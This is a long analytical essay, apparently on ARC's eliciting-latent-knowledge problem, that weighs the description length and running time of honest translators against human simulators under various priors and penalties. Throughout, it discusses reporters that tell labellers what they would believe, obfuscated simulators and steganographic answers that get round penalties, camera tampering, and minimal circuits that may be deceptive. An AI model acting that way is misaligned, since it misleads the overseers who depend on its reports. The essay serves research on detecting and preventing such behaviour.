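The direct translator needs none of those relationships, because the predictor has already worked out what follows from what. It needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. If the definition of concept i takes t_i bits, then

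K(translator|W) ≈ t₁ + t₂ + … + t_n

Both reporters must also connect English words to human concepts, and that part cancels.

As a toy example with invented figures, suppose a person has 1,000 concepts and it takes 200 bits to describe how each relates to the others, so H is 200,000 bits. The inference procedure takes 10,000 bits and the video's address takes 20, so the simulator takes 210,020 bits. If every concept matches a single variable with a 20-bit address, the translator takes 20,000 bits, less than a tenth as much. Christiano and colleagues also had the intuition at first that the translator would be simpler, which suggested that a penalty on complexity might be enough.

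Their counterexample is a predictor whose model of the world is very different from a person's. Suppose each human concept corresponds to an irregular combination of 100 of the predictor's variables. Each definition now takes 2,000 bits and the translator takes 2 million, while the simulator is the same length as before. The translator and the simulator are equally long when a typical concept needs ten or eleven addresses.

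Training a separate reporter for each question favors the translator, because a translator that only locates diamonds needs one definition, while a simulator needs most of the person's model to answer even one question well. The simulator would then be shorter only if that single definition took more than about 10,500 addresses. Christiano and colleagues think this approach still fails in the worst case, because they see no obvious upper limit on how complicated one definition could become. They imagine a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room, using a predictor that reasons about physics at ever lower levels, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and finally fields. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that physics would eventually run out of lower levels, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

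The report describes the counterexample as a case where the predictor's net is "very big", but size alone wouldn't make the translator more complex than the simulator. Addresses get longer only very slowly as the number of variables grows, and a short loop can check every point in a large space. The translator becomes more complex than the simulator only if its definitions become long and irregular as the predictor improves. The report gives reasons why this could happen, such as how little anyone understands of the computations inside large language models, but it doesn't prove that it happens in any actual network.

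In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be coherent, but it can be improbable. ARC chose this standard because a strategy that works for today's systems might fail suddenly with more capable ones. By that standard, the complexity penalty fails if the simulator is shorter than the truthful reporter for even one possible predictor. ARC's argument therefore didn't need to include an estimate of how many real predictors are like that, and it doesn't include one.

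### When the predictor already models people

The calculation so far assumes that the simulator has to add a model of a person, but a predictor trained on a wide range of data may already have one. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which Christiano wrote earlier in 2021, gives this as a reason for concern, because a system that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, while it may need new machinery to put its own conclusions into words.

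The simulator's length then no longer includes H and is little more than the length of a pointer to "what the labeller would say". The table below uses 1,000 bits for this, a figure Christiano used as an illustration.

| What the predictor contains | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| One variable per human concept | 20,000 bits | 210,020 bits |
| 100 unrelated variables per concept | 2,000,000 bits | 210,020 bits |
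| One variable per concept, and a model of the labeller | up to 20,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 100 unrelated variables per concept, and a model of the labeller | up to 2,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

In the bottom two rows the simulator can be shorter even if the predictor is modest in size and uses familiar concepts.

The translator's figures there are upper limits because the translator may also be able to reuse the model of the labeller. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a later analysis that grew out of joint work with Christiano, treats this as an open question. It compares two systems that share a world model and a deduction process and differ only in the last step. The honest system translates each deduced statement into English. The other looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers a to question q" and outputs a. It doesn't need to understand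 q because it can pass q along as a string of characters.

Taken alone, the honest last step is much longer, since it has to encode what English sentences mean. But a world model with people in it must already contain a lot of information about English, and reusing that information might save the honest step all of its extra length. The analysis describes two cases in which it wouldn't. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract what their words mean. If it represents people's reasoning at a higher level, including their biases, the shortest way to reuse it may copy those biases too, and the "honest" system would then give the same wrong answers as the one that reports what a person would believe.

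### Does the translator's complexity have a limit?

One reader of ARC's report argued that if the translator could be arbitrarily complex, no training process could find it, so any solution would have to show that its complexity has a limit. Christiano replied that ARC believes in a limit of this kind. The translator may be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but probably not relative to the predictor. If a fact counts as known only when the predictor uses it to predict better, then whatever extracts the fact shouldn't need to be more complex than the predictor itself, apart from an amount that depends on the person's model. They were discussing computation, but the same reasoning about length would give

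K(translator|W) ≤ K(W) + h

where h depends only on the person's model.

This limit rises with the predictor's complexity. Christiano's example was a translator with 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity. For a trillion-bit predictor, the translator would take a billion bits. The two together are only a thousandth longer than the predictor alone, so learning an honest reporter may well be feasible. But if a simulator takes ten million bits, it is a hundred times shorter than the translator, and a penalty on length would select it.

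Another participant doubted the limit itself. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside. The reporter would then have to compute that, and for other questions the remaining calculation could be arbitrarily long. One way to deal with this is to count a fact as known only if a program that scores below a chosen number on Levin's measure of length and running time can read it from the predictor's activity. This limits the translator by ruling out the hardest questions.

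The simulator might also grow if labellers have AI assistants, because more resources for the predictor would also produce better assistants, and the reporter would then have to simulate better-informed people. Christiano agreed that this effect was real but expected it to be weaker for description length than for computation, because the complexity of the best theory people could reach by doing science probably has a limit. The assistants would also share most of their weights with the predictor, so much of their knowledge would already be available to the reporter.

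### Letting honesty pay for itself

Some months before the report, Christiano had proposed a way to cancel the simulator's advantage when the predictor already models people. In his example, the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion. The honest output adds 10,000 bits and the simulating output adds 1,000. The totals are N + 10,000 and N + 1,000, so an ordinary simplicity prior favours the simulator by 9,000 bits, or odds of 2^9000 to 1.

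The proposal was to train a system with both outputs, and to fill in its description in two stages. The first stage sets both outputs and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage draws the rest of the world model at random, again and again, until the two outputs agree on every training question. If only a fraction f of the random draws would pass this test, then picking one that passes takes log₂(1/f) fewer bits than picking one freely. The total is

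N + 11,000 − log₂(1/f)

The honest output fixes what the words mean, so the outputs agree only if the people in the world model use words with those meanings. Christiano supposed that a random model of people would do this about as rarely as a random description of English would be correct, which makes f 2^(−10,000). Constraining the people in this way takes 10,000 bits off the total, which offsets the bits needed for the honest output and leaves N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

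That only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano suggested using a more careful labelling process that catches some errors in the ordinary labels, so that a simulator of the ordinary process no longer fits the data. If a simulator of the careful process takes 2,000 bits, the two-output system is ahead by 1,000 bits. Christiano called the assumptions behind these figures somewhat heroic, and soon afterwards wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the algorithm probably hadn't succeeded.

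*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* explains several ways it fails. In the two-stage procedure, any system, including a dishonest one, can impose any condition on the second stage using only the bits needed to state it. For example, a dishonest system could require that one part of each training input be predictable from another part. That condition takes few bits to state, but it forces the world model to be nearly correct, including on how people use language, so the dishonest system saves a huge number of bits. An honest system could add the same condition, but then most of the saving from language would already have been counted.

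One repair is to test the condition on every possible input instead of only the training inputs, so that the data can't leak into it. But on questions people can't answer, the honest output should differ from theirs, so the condition has to make an exception wherever the person wouldn't understand the question. A model of a person who understands nothing passes this test because every question is an exception, and the saving in complexity disappears. The analysis calls this problem "humans with rocks for brains" and describes it as close to fatal for the repaired version. It suggests specifying, without reference to the model of a person, a set of basic facts on which people are reliable, but doesn't show how.

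### Changing the penalty

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for other ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

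Some proposals relied on the fact that the video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases and a direct translator doesn't, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, it picks one at random and answers as if that one were real, so its answers vary a great deal, but the variation has nothing to do with whether the diamond is safe.

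Other proposals penalised a reporter if it was easy to convert into a predictor of human behaviour, since a human simulator must contain a model of a person. The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, a program scrambled so that it still gives the same answers but is useless for any other purpose. It would avoid the penalty, just as a translator would.

These counterexamples have a common structure. If the simulator is d bits shorter than the translator, then any trick that takes fewer than d bits to describe can be added to the simulator, and the result is still shorter than the translator:

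K(simulator with trick|W) ≤ K(simulator|W) + K(trick)

A gap of a million bits leaves room for a random number generator, a scrambler and much else, but many tricks would be too long to fit in a gap of 500 bits. The prize round is therefore most informative about cases in which the translator is already much longer than the simulator. ARC's counterexamples usually also assume that the simulator is much faster, because a penalty on computation could otherwise change the result.

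The proposals that won prizes needed more elaborate counterexamples. Several would reward the reporter for giving answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a reporter could pass information in code through its choice of wording or, if the designers prevent that, through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

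In another prize-winning family of proposals, designers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalise each reporter only for how much it differs from the previous one. For a weak enough predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. After that, updating it might always take fewer bits than adding a model of a person. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small changes.

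ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, a predictor can work cell by cell or in terms of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no useful halfway point between the two methods. When the predictor begins to use the new one, even slightly, the translator needs a complete new set of definitions at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be shorter than adding the definitions. The result would be a reporter that translates honestly from some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

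### How far real systems are from the worst case

Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some solution works for every possible predictor. A solution for actual networks could be much easier. Language models learn from human writing, so training strongly favours the concepts that people use, and a translation from those concepts would be short. This may not last as models improve. The best possible predictor of a room would track its air molecules, and human concepts stop being the most useful ones somewhere between today's models and that extreme. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that some of the computation in language models already has no short explanation in human terms.

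Human writing also teaches a model much about what people believe and say, which shortens the simulator. Language models therefore probably belong near the third row of the table, where both reporters are fairly short and may share much of their description. The gap between them could then be small, and neither the worst-case argument nor the toy figures can show which is shorter. Experiments that train models on flawed human answers can test this more directly. A small gap would also allow fewer tricks for getting around penalties, so some of the penalties that ARC rejected might work on such a model.

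## What changes when computation has a price as well?

So far we have considered only description length in comparing the direct translator, which reads answers out of the predictor's own variables, with the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe. They also differ in how much computation they need. To answer a single question, the simulator has to run inference through a person's whole model of the world, while the translator may only need to look something up. A penalty on running time might therefore favour the translator even when its description is longer. Christiano and colleagues could not rule this out, and thought such a penalty more promising than one on complexity.

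### Ways to charge for time

Levin's measure, Kt, adds log₂ t to the length l of a program that runs for t steps. The logarithm comes from a search procedure in which a computer runs every possible program at once and gives each program of length l a 2^(−l) share of its time. A program that needs t steps finishes once the computer has taken about 2^l × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would take to find a solution and run it.

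Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) turned this into a probability distribution called the *speed prior*. To sample from it, a computer tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the computer gets a budget of 2^i steps, so a budget twice as large is half as likely. The computer then runs a program whose bits also come from coin tosses, and the remaining budget halves each time the program reads another bit.

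This procedure charges for each bit twice, because the coin has to land the right way and the bit also uses up half the remaining time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, a program's weight under Schmidhuber's prior is

2^(−2l) / t

They proposed a variant with weight 2^(−l)/t, which counts length once and matches Kt exactly. *The New AI*, a later paper by Schmidhuber, presents the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing things, not the shortest. That is true in the long run. As a data sequence grows, the ratio of a slow program's running time to a fast one's can increase without limit, while both stay the same length. But between two programs with fixed lengths and running times, Schmidhuber's prior gives length more weight than Kt does.

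The *circuit-size prior* gives a circuit with c gates a weight of about 2^(−c). A circuit has no loops, so a computation that repeats a step a thousand times needs a thousand copies of the gates for that step. The number of gates thus measures description and work together. Evan Hubinger's essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* counts this as an advantage, because nobody has to choose an exchange rate between bits and steps. (One bit per gate is a simplification. Each gate's inputs need addresses, so writing down a large circuit takes dozens of bits per gate.)

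Christiano and colleagues use a simpler penalty. They multiply the reporter's running time by a constant and add the result to the training loss, so each step increases the loss by the same amount.

### A million steps against a billion

As an invented example, suppose the translator takes 5,000 bits to describe and runs for 10^6 steps per question, while the simulator takes 3,000 bits and runs for 10^9 steps. The last column of the table shows the translator after the predictor has grown so large that reading the answer from it takes 10^12 steps. The circuit row assumes one gate per step.

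| Charge | Translator, 10^6 steps | Simulator, 10^9 steps | Translator, 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Kt | 5,020 | 3,030 | 5,040 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 10,020 | 6,030 | 10,040 |
| Length plus 10^−5 bits per step | 5,010 | 13,000 | 10,005,000 |
| Circuit size | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 |

The difference in running time hardly affects Kt, which counts only the logarithm of the number of steps. The simulator takes a thousand times as many steps as the translator, which adds only ten bits to its Kt relative to the translator's. To offset a 2,000-bit difference in length, it would have to run 2^2000 times as long as the translator, a number with more than 600 digits. Among solutions that anyone could actually run, running time can therefore change which has the lower Kt only when their lengths are within a few dozen bits of each other.

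Adding a penalty for each step of computation can reverse the order. At 10^−5 bits per step, the translator's total is 5,010 bits and the simulator's is 13,000. The two tie at a penalty of about two bits per million steps, and any larger penalty favours the translator.

The price can also be too high. A table that stores the answers to 500,000 yes-or-no training questions takes 500,000 bits, far more than either reporter, but finds each answer in about 20 steps. At one bit per step, the translator's total is 1,005,000 bits and the table's is lower, even though the table is useless for new questions. In this example, the translator has the lowest total only if the price is between two bits per million steps and about half a bit per step.

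That wide range disappears as the predictor grows. With a penalty of 10^−5 bits per step, the translator is no longer favored once it needs more than 800 million steps. At 10^12 steps, it is both longer and slower than the simulator, so no penalty on steps can favor it.

Hubinger gives an example in which a penalty on computation time produces a bad rule subtler than a lookup table. A model has to learn how balls bounce in a box, and in the training data each ball only ever hits its near neighbours. The shortest rule checks every pair of balls for a collision. A faster rule checks only neighbours, and it fails once the balls start to mix. More varied data would fix this case, but the example shows how a time penalty favours solutions that skip any work training never made necessary. Checking whether a camera still shows the real room could be such work.

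### Reusing the predictor's work

The last column of the table assumes that the simulator's running time stays at 10^9 steps however large the predictor becomes. Christiano and colleagues doubt this, and their doubt is the main reason to hope that a speed penalty might work.

Nobody can do perfect inference about the real world, because it contains problems that are far too hard, such as working out a message from its encrypted form. A simulator therefore has to approximate, and it could always get more answers right by computing for longer. The translator can reuse the inference that the predictor has already done to predict the video, with no added penalty for that computation, and a larger predictor gives it more to reuse. If a simulator needed 10^15 steps to match the answers that the translator reads out in 10^12, a penalty of 10^−5 bits per step would come to ten billion bits for the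 simulator and ten million for the translator.

For this to work, the training questions must be hard enough that a simulator keeps gaining from extra computation. But people also have to supply the answers, and questions that people can answer reliably may not need much inference. Harder questions don't necessarily help. An encrypted message, for example, would probably be too hard for both the translator and the simulator, so it would give neither an advantage.

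The translator also has to be the way to save time that takes the fewest bits to describe. Training could instead speed up the simulator with a shortcut that takes 200 bits to describe, such as skipping the parts of a person's model that are irrelevant to the question. Hubinger thinks this is where the argument really fails. Training still has to penalize length to some degree, or it would favor lookup tables, and the penalty for the translator's extra length may then outweigh the benefit of the time it saves.

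Christiano and colleagues suggest two ways to make simulation take more computation. One is to compare a reporter's answers across many different inputs and penalise inconsistencies. A simulator that considers each input separately might describe tampering in one scene and miss it in a nearly identical one. To avoid the penalty, it would have to consider the other inputs it might have received, and there are exponentially many of these. But the researchers suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, and that the work needed to find it may depend on the person's model and not on the size of the predictor.

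The other suggestion is to penalize the reporter for the predictor's computation too, up to the last variable that the reporter reads. A predictor that models events in order computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show for the rest of the video. The translator can stop at the theft, but the simulator needs the whole video because the fake screen in front of the camera might later rip and reveal the theft.

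The counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the tampering has succeeded, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it actually is. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it knows either what people will believe or what is true, and here it reports that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, the penalty on computation time can select for it.

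### A world that is short to describe and slow to run

Low-level physics is a difficult case for a speed penalty. A predictor that uses the laws of physics may have a short description, because the laws are brief, but running it takes a lot of computation. Hubinger notes that the equation for the standard model of particle physics fits on a single page, while quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate.

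*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a working note that came before the 2021 report, works through a simple version with specific numbers. The whole world is a Game of Life board, and a person watches a video of a section of 10^10 by 10^10 cells. Each frame is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and each number is the count of live cells in a block of 10^7 by 10^7. A new frame arrives every 10^8 time steps.

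The rules of the game fit in a few lines, but a predictor that applies them to every cell makes 10^20 × 10^8 = 10^28 updates between one frame and the next. To recognise a pattern filling one block, a translator must examine 10^14 cells. The simulator works from the video that the predictor has already produced, which has a million numbers per frame. In the 2021 report's version of this example, the translator's work grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object and the simulator's grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator needs less computation. It is also shorter for large enough objects, because the translator has to specify which cell patterns count as which objects.

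This case is a weak forecast about real systems. Nobody could run a predictor that makes 10^28 updates per frame, so any predictor that people can run must use shortcuts. Those shortcuts may well include the objects people talk about, because objects save computation. Limiting the predictor's own running time could thus reduce the computation the translator needs, although the shortcuts could also be unfamiliar to people.

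### Counting what the reporter depends on

A translator works only with the predictor it was made for, because it relies on particular variables having particular meanings. A simulator works with almost any predictor that outputs a video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. Their counterexample is a simulator that memorises the intended predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other. If the predictor has a short description, as in the Game of Life, memorising it adds little complexity. It could even be enough for the simulator to check only the predictor's size.

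The *circuit distillation prior*, a proposal from 2022, tries to close these loopholes by counting gates. Write c(f) for the number of gates in a reporter f, and M for the predictor. Draw a random circuit M′ from the circuit-size prior, and keep it only if f still gives the right training answers when attached to M′ instead of M. Among reporters that answer the training questions correctly and consistently, the prior gives f the weight

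p*(f) = 2^(−c(f)) × P(M′ = M | f works with M′)

The second factor is large if knowing that f works almost forces the predictor to be M. By Bayes' rule, it equals the weight of M, which is 2^(−c(M)), divided by the total weight of all circuits with which f works. The smallest of these dominates the total. If it has m(f) gates, then taking logarithms gives f a cost of

c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − m(f)

The translator does almost none of the inference itself, so the argument takes M to be the smallest circuit it works with. Then m equals c(M), and the translator's cost is just c(translator). The simulator needs at most the part of M that models people, which one can call H. Its cost is c(simulator) + c(M) − c(H). Under the plain circuit-size prior, the translator wins only if

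c(translator) < c(simulator)

Under the distillation prior, it is enough that

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(non-human part of M)

In the last column of the table, the translator has 10^12 gates and the simulator has 10^9. The translator now wins if the part of the predictor that doesn't model people has 3 × 10^12 gates, and loses if it has 10^11.

Memorising the predictor no longer helps the simulator. Checking each gate of M takes the simulator one gate and adds only one gate to the smallest circuit that passes. Checking the predictor's size doesn't help either, because a huge number of circuits are the same size as M. A cleverer test might confirm that the circuit is M without looking at most of it. The translator would then be favoured only if it were smaller than the simulator and this test combined. Such a test seems hard to build, but nothing in the proposal rules it out.

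The prior still fails when the predictor is small compared with the translator. Another weak point is the step that sets m equal to c(M) for the translator. Instead of a real predictor, someone could attach a fake one, which contains the model of a person, runs the simulator, and writes the simulator's answers into the places where the translator looks. On the Game of Life board, the fake might need around 10^20 gates to fill in every cell, far fewer than the 10^28 updates of the real predictor. If the fake is smaller than M and writing the answers takes b gates, the condition becomes

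c(translator) < 2c(simulator) + b

The translator still has the advantage if writing an answer into the predictor's variables takes about as many gates as reading it out. It can lose that advantage if writing is much easier than reading, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product.

Hubinger raises another problem, which applies to every prior of this kind. Paul Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. The conjecture has some intuitive support, because a system that pursues another goal and behaves well only as a means to it needs extra steps to work out that it should behave well. It may not need many, since it could work this out once and store the conclusion. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an earlier essay by Hubinger, argues that the conjecture can also fail outright. For some tasks, the smallest circuit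 might search for a good policy. The quickest way to search is to look for policies that are easy to find, which probably means ones with short descriptions. The penalty on gates would then apply to the search, while description length would determine which policy it finds.

One reply is that the smallest circuit could have the best policy built in and skip the search. That seems right for one narrow task, but less so for a system that must handle more tasks than it can store policies for.

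### What a real network pays for

Ordinary training does not penalize a solution for the computation time it uses. In a standard dense network, every input triggers the same multiplications in every layer, whether or not the solution uses them, so a solution that finishes its work in ten layers takes exactly as much computation to run as one that needs ninety. Training adjusts the weights of one circuit whose size and running time the designers fixed in advance, so critics of these priors have some justification for objecting that it does not search over programs or circuits of different sizes.

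A fixed budget still rules out any solution that doesn't fit. It may also indirectly penalize larger solutions, since the same weights have to serve many tasks and a solution that occupies less of the network leaves more room for other tasks. Both pressures act on a solution's size and its depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to measure the depth available. They break a network into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n operations in sequence, because pairs can be added in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 models they found upper bounds on the depth of one pass ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in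 *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A network with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 8,600. Doubling the width adds 400 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown only slowly in recent years.

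These figures are upper limits, and they don't show that training favours shallow solutions within those limits, but they do show that "10^12 steps" can mean very different things. A translator that checks a trillion positions for a diamond can check them all in parallel and combine the results in about 40 further sequential steps, so it is extremely large but shallow. A simulator that follows a person's reasoning from one belief to the next might be small but deep. In that case, a limit on size would exclude the translator and a limit on depth would exclude the simulator. The depth the simulator needs depends on the question, since people recognise a diamond on a screen in a fraction of a second but may take an hour to work out whether a set of accounts is fraudulent.

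The layer at which a fact becomes available also matters. If an 80-layer network works out at layer 50 that the diamond is gone, and at layer 75 what the video will show, a translator has 30 layers left to produce its answer and a simulator has five. This resembles the penalty for using late variables that Christiano and colleagues proposed, except that the architecture imposes it automatically. It applies only within a single forward pass.

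Designers could penalize computation by choosing smaller networks, but Hubinger points out that this can hurt performance. As networks grow, their performance on new data often gets worse around the size that can just fit the training data, and then improves again. The smallest network that fits would therefore be near the worst point. Penalizing depth looks less harmful, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well.

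### Time that varies

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on time. Each token that a language model writes becomes input to another pass, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning at a depth of 8,600 allow a chain of up to 86 million operations. The model can then use solutions that are too slow to fit into one pass. If training also penalises long reasoning, each extra token counts against a solution, much as each step does in the table. No published experiment on such penalties appears to have tested whether they shift a model between reporting the truth and reporting what a grader would believe.

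Within a single pass, a solution that takes more steps in sequence also takes longer to describe, as in a circuit. If a standard Transformer needs to repeat an operation 50 times in sequence, it has to learn the operation again in each layer it uses, because each layer has its own weights. When the model writes, the same weights run again for every token, so a solution can be short to describe but slow to run, like a program with a loop. The more a system relies on repeated passes, the less its time limit protects against short, slow solutions.

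In a standard Transformer, results from late layers can also get back to early ones only through written tokens. To build on a late conclusion, the model has to put it into words first. It may therefore already do some of the work of translating internal variables into language, in which case honest reporting would take less extra computation. This is only a possibility, since training on hard problems rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not its words keep their usual meaning.

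Newer designs can repeat computation without words, which can greatly increase its depth. A *looped* Transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times, and some experimental models feed that state back in place of written tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a Google model that produces text by refining a whole block of it over many steps. By an automated count, the model's depth is at most 608,016 if people can't read the intermediate steps, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding standard model. If they can, the maximum between readable points drops to 23,571. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's Astra may use a looped design, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

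### Whether the price favours one kind of solution

A penalty on computation favours whichever target takes the least computation beyond what the system does anyway, whether it is outcome-defined or internally defined. That target may not be the one with the shortest description.

For a cleaning robot that only reacts to what it sees, aiming at a clean image takes less computation than aiming at a clean floor, because the robot receives the image as input but has to infer the state of the floor. Aiming at a predicted human verdict often takes a lot of computation, because the robot would have to work out what someone would think as well as what is there. The order can change for a robot that plans ahead. To predict tomorrow's image, a detailed world model first predicts the state of tomorrow's floor and then works out how it will look through the camera. A robot that aims at a clean floor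 can skip the second step.

Tampering can undo that advantage. Once the robot plans to tape a photograph over the lens, it can predict tomorrow's image without predicting anything about the floor. A robot that cares about the floor still has to predict where the dirt will be.

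## How much does the answer depend on the language of description?

Several of the comparisons above depended on small differences in description length. Given a full world model, "keep the floor clean" and "keep the image looking clean" each take about 20 bits, and a different choice of short names could make either one 15 bits shorter than the other. These counts depend on the language used to write the descriptions. The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the language changes a description's length by at most a constant, but that constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, and even a compact interpreter usually takes hundreds of bits.

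### Two machines that disagree

Take the household robot whose world model has 2^20 variables. Machines A and B each read a program and output the variable that the robot should aim at. On both machines, the opening bits determine how to read the rest:

- After 1, the next 4 bits pick one of 16 favourite variables.
- After 01, the next 20 bits give the address of any variable.
- After 00, the rest is an ordinary program in a general-purpose language, which makes both machines universal.

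Machine A's favourites are things in the room, including the floor. Machine B's are the robot's own inputs, including the camera image. Unless some ordinary program happens to produce one of the addresses more cheaply, the lengths are:

| Target | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| The floor | 5 bits | 22 bits |
| The camera image | 22 bits | 5 bits |

On machine A, the outcome-defined goal is 17 bits shorter than the internally defined one, which gives it odds of 131,072 to 1 under the universal prior. On machine B, the odds are reversed.

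Neither machine is especially contrived. Machine A would suit someone who writes cleaning plans, and machine B someone who writes camera drivers. To imitate machine A, a program for machine B has to list A's 16 favourites, which takes 320 bits, plus some instructions, so the constant C might be 400 bits. That limit is correct, but it is too loose to decide a comparison where the difference is 17 bits.

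Sterkenburg explains that the frequent reply that the constant stops mattering as data accumulate applies when someone fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer sequences. The two machines' complexities per symbol then converge. For one particular sequence, someone who chooses the machines afterwards can make the difference as large as they like. A goal is one particular object and doesn't grow, so more data that fits both goals doesn't change the 17-bit gap.

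The theorem does protect large gaps. Changing the machine moves each length by at most C, and in the worst case the two lengths move in opposite directions, so

gap on B ≥ gap on A − 2C

With C at 400 bits, a lead of more than 800 bits on machine A would survive the move to machine B.

### Is any language the right one?

Sterkenburg argues that the theory itself doesn't pick out a natural machine. The universal prior is valued because its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. The proof requires the prior to give every such process some positive weight, but it doesn't require simpler processes to get more. Feeding the machine tosses of a biased coin even produces the same family of priors, though the weights then no longer correspond neatly to program lengths. So the guarantee gives no reason to prefer short descriptions,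 let alone descriptions that are short on machine A.

Sterkenburg applies this to experiments in which networks with random weights favoured functions that compress well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to calling the networks' bias a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Every computable method approximates that prior on some machine, and none of these approximations keeps the guarantee. Researchers can usefully borrow the coding theory, which translates between probabilities and description lengths. They can use it to describe a particular network's bias, and then ask which kinds of data suit that bias.

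Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that simplicity in the absolute is empty, and try to replace it. In their example, an unknown rule maps the numbers 0 to 18 to one another. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does it send 0? The rule f(x) = x gives 0. The rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder on division by 19

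fits the same three examples and gives 9. Logic doesn't favour either rule. Past success with plain rules doesn't help either, because learning from past problems which rules to expect is another learning problem with the same gap in it. In their view, the difference is that we could have reached the plain rule before seeing all the data, whereas picking out the other rule in advance would have meant writing in information equivalent to the three examples.

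They therefore measure how *accessible* a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer the learner could use to find it. To get the text of *Hamlet*, a reader with nothing else needs all of it, a computer on the internet needs a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play needs only its name. The learner's *information vantage point*, q, is everything it can draw on, and the relevant complexity of a piece of information x is in effect K(x|q). If q already contains an interpreter for another language, switching to that language adds only the length of the interpreter's address.

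Their main theorem compares M^q, the universal prior with access to q, with any rival predictor whose code is p. Measure each predictor's loss on the data x in bits. Then, up to a constant,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ K(x|q) − K(x|p, q)

where K stands for a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The right-hand side is the number of bits that p contains about the data and q does not. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already holds information about the data, and no short program can create such information.

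This makes the choice between machines A and B depend on the robot. If the floor has a short description given what the robot already holds, it is the more accessible target. For a pretrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could include the network's weights, so the same goal might become easier or harder to describe as training goes on. But the theorem is about total prediction error. A learner that initially favors the wrong hypothesis too strongly by 17 bits loses about 17 bits once, then recovers. That loss hardly matters for prediction, but a robot that acts on the wrong goal may do damage before the evidence corrects it.

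### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

The floor robot and the image robot at least behave differently when someone covers the lens. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a problem that remains even when an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation. They asked whether an AI system could work out what people want from their behavior, given that people plan imperfectly.

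Their set-up has three parts. A *policy* π gives the agent's action in each situation. A *reward function* R scores every action in every situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever biases the agent has. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. For a robot that cleans floors, the natural pair is a competent planner and a reward for clean floors, but these pairs fit equally well:

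- The robot wants nothing, and its planner outputs π whatever the reward function is.
- The robot wants, in each situation, exactly the action that π takes, and its planner greedily picks the action with the highest score.
- The robot dislikes every action that π takes, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest score.

These degenerate pairs are also about as short as any pair can be. Applying p to R takes one short instruction, so a description of any fitting pair gives a description of π that is only slightly longer. Another short instruction builds any of the three degenerate pairs from π. Hence, for every fitting pair (p, R),

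K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

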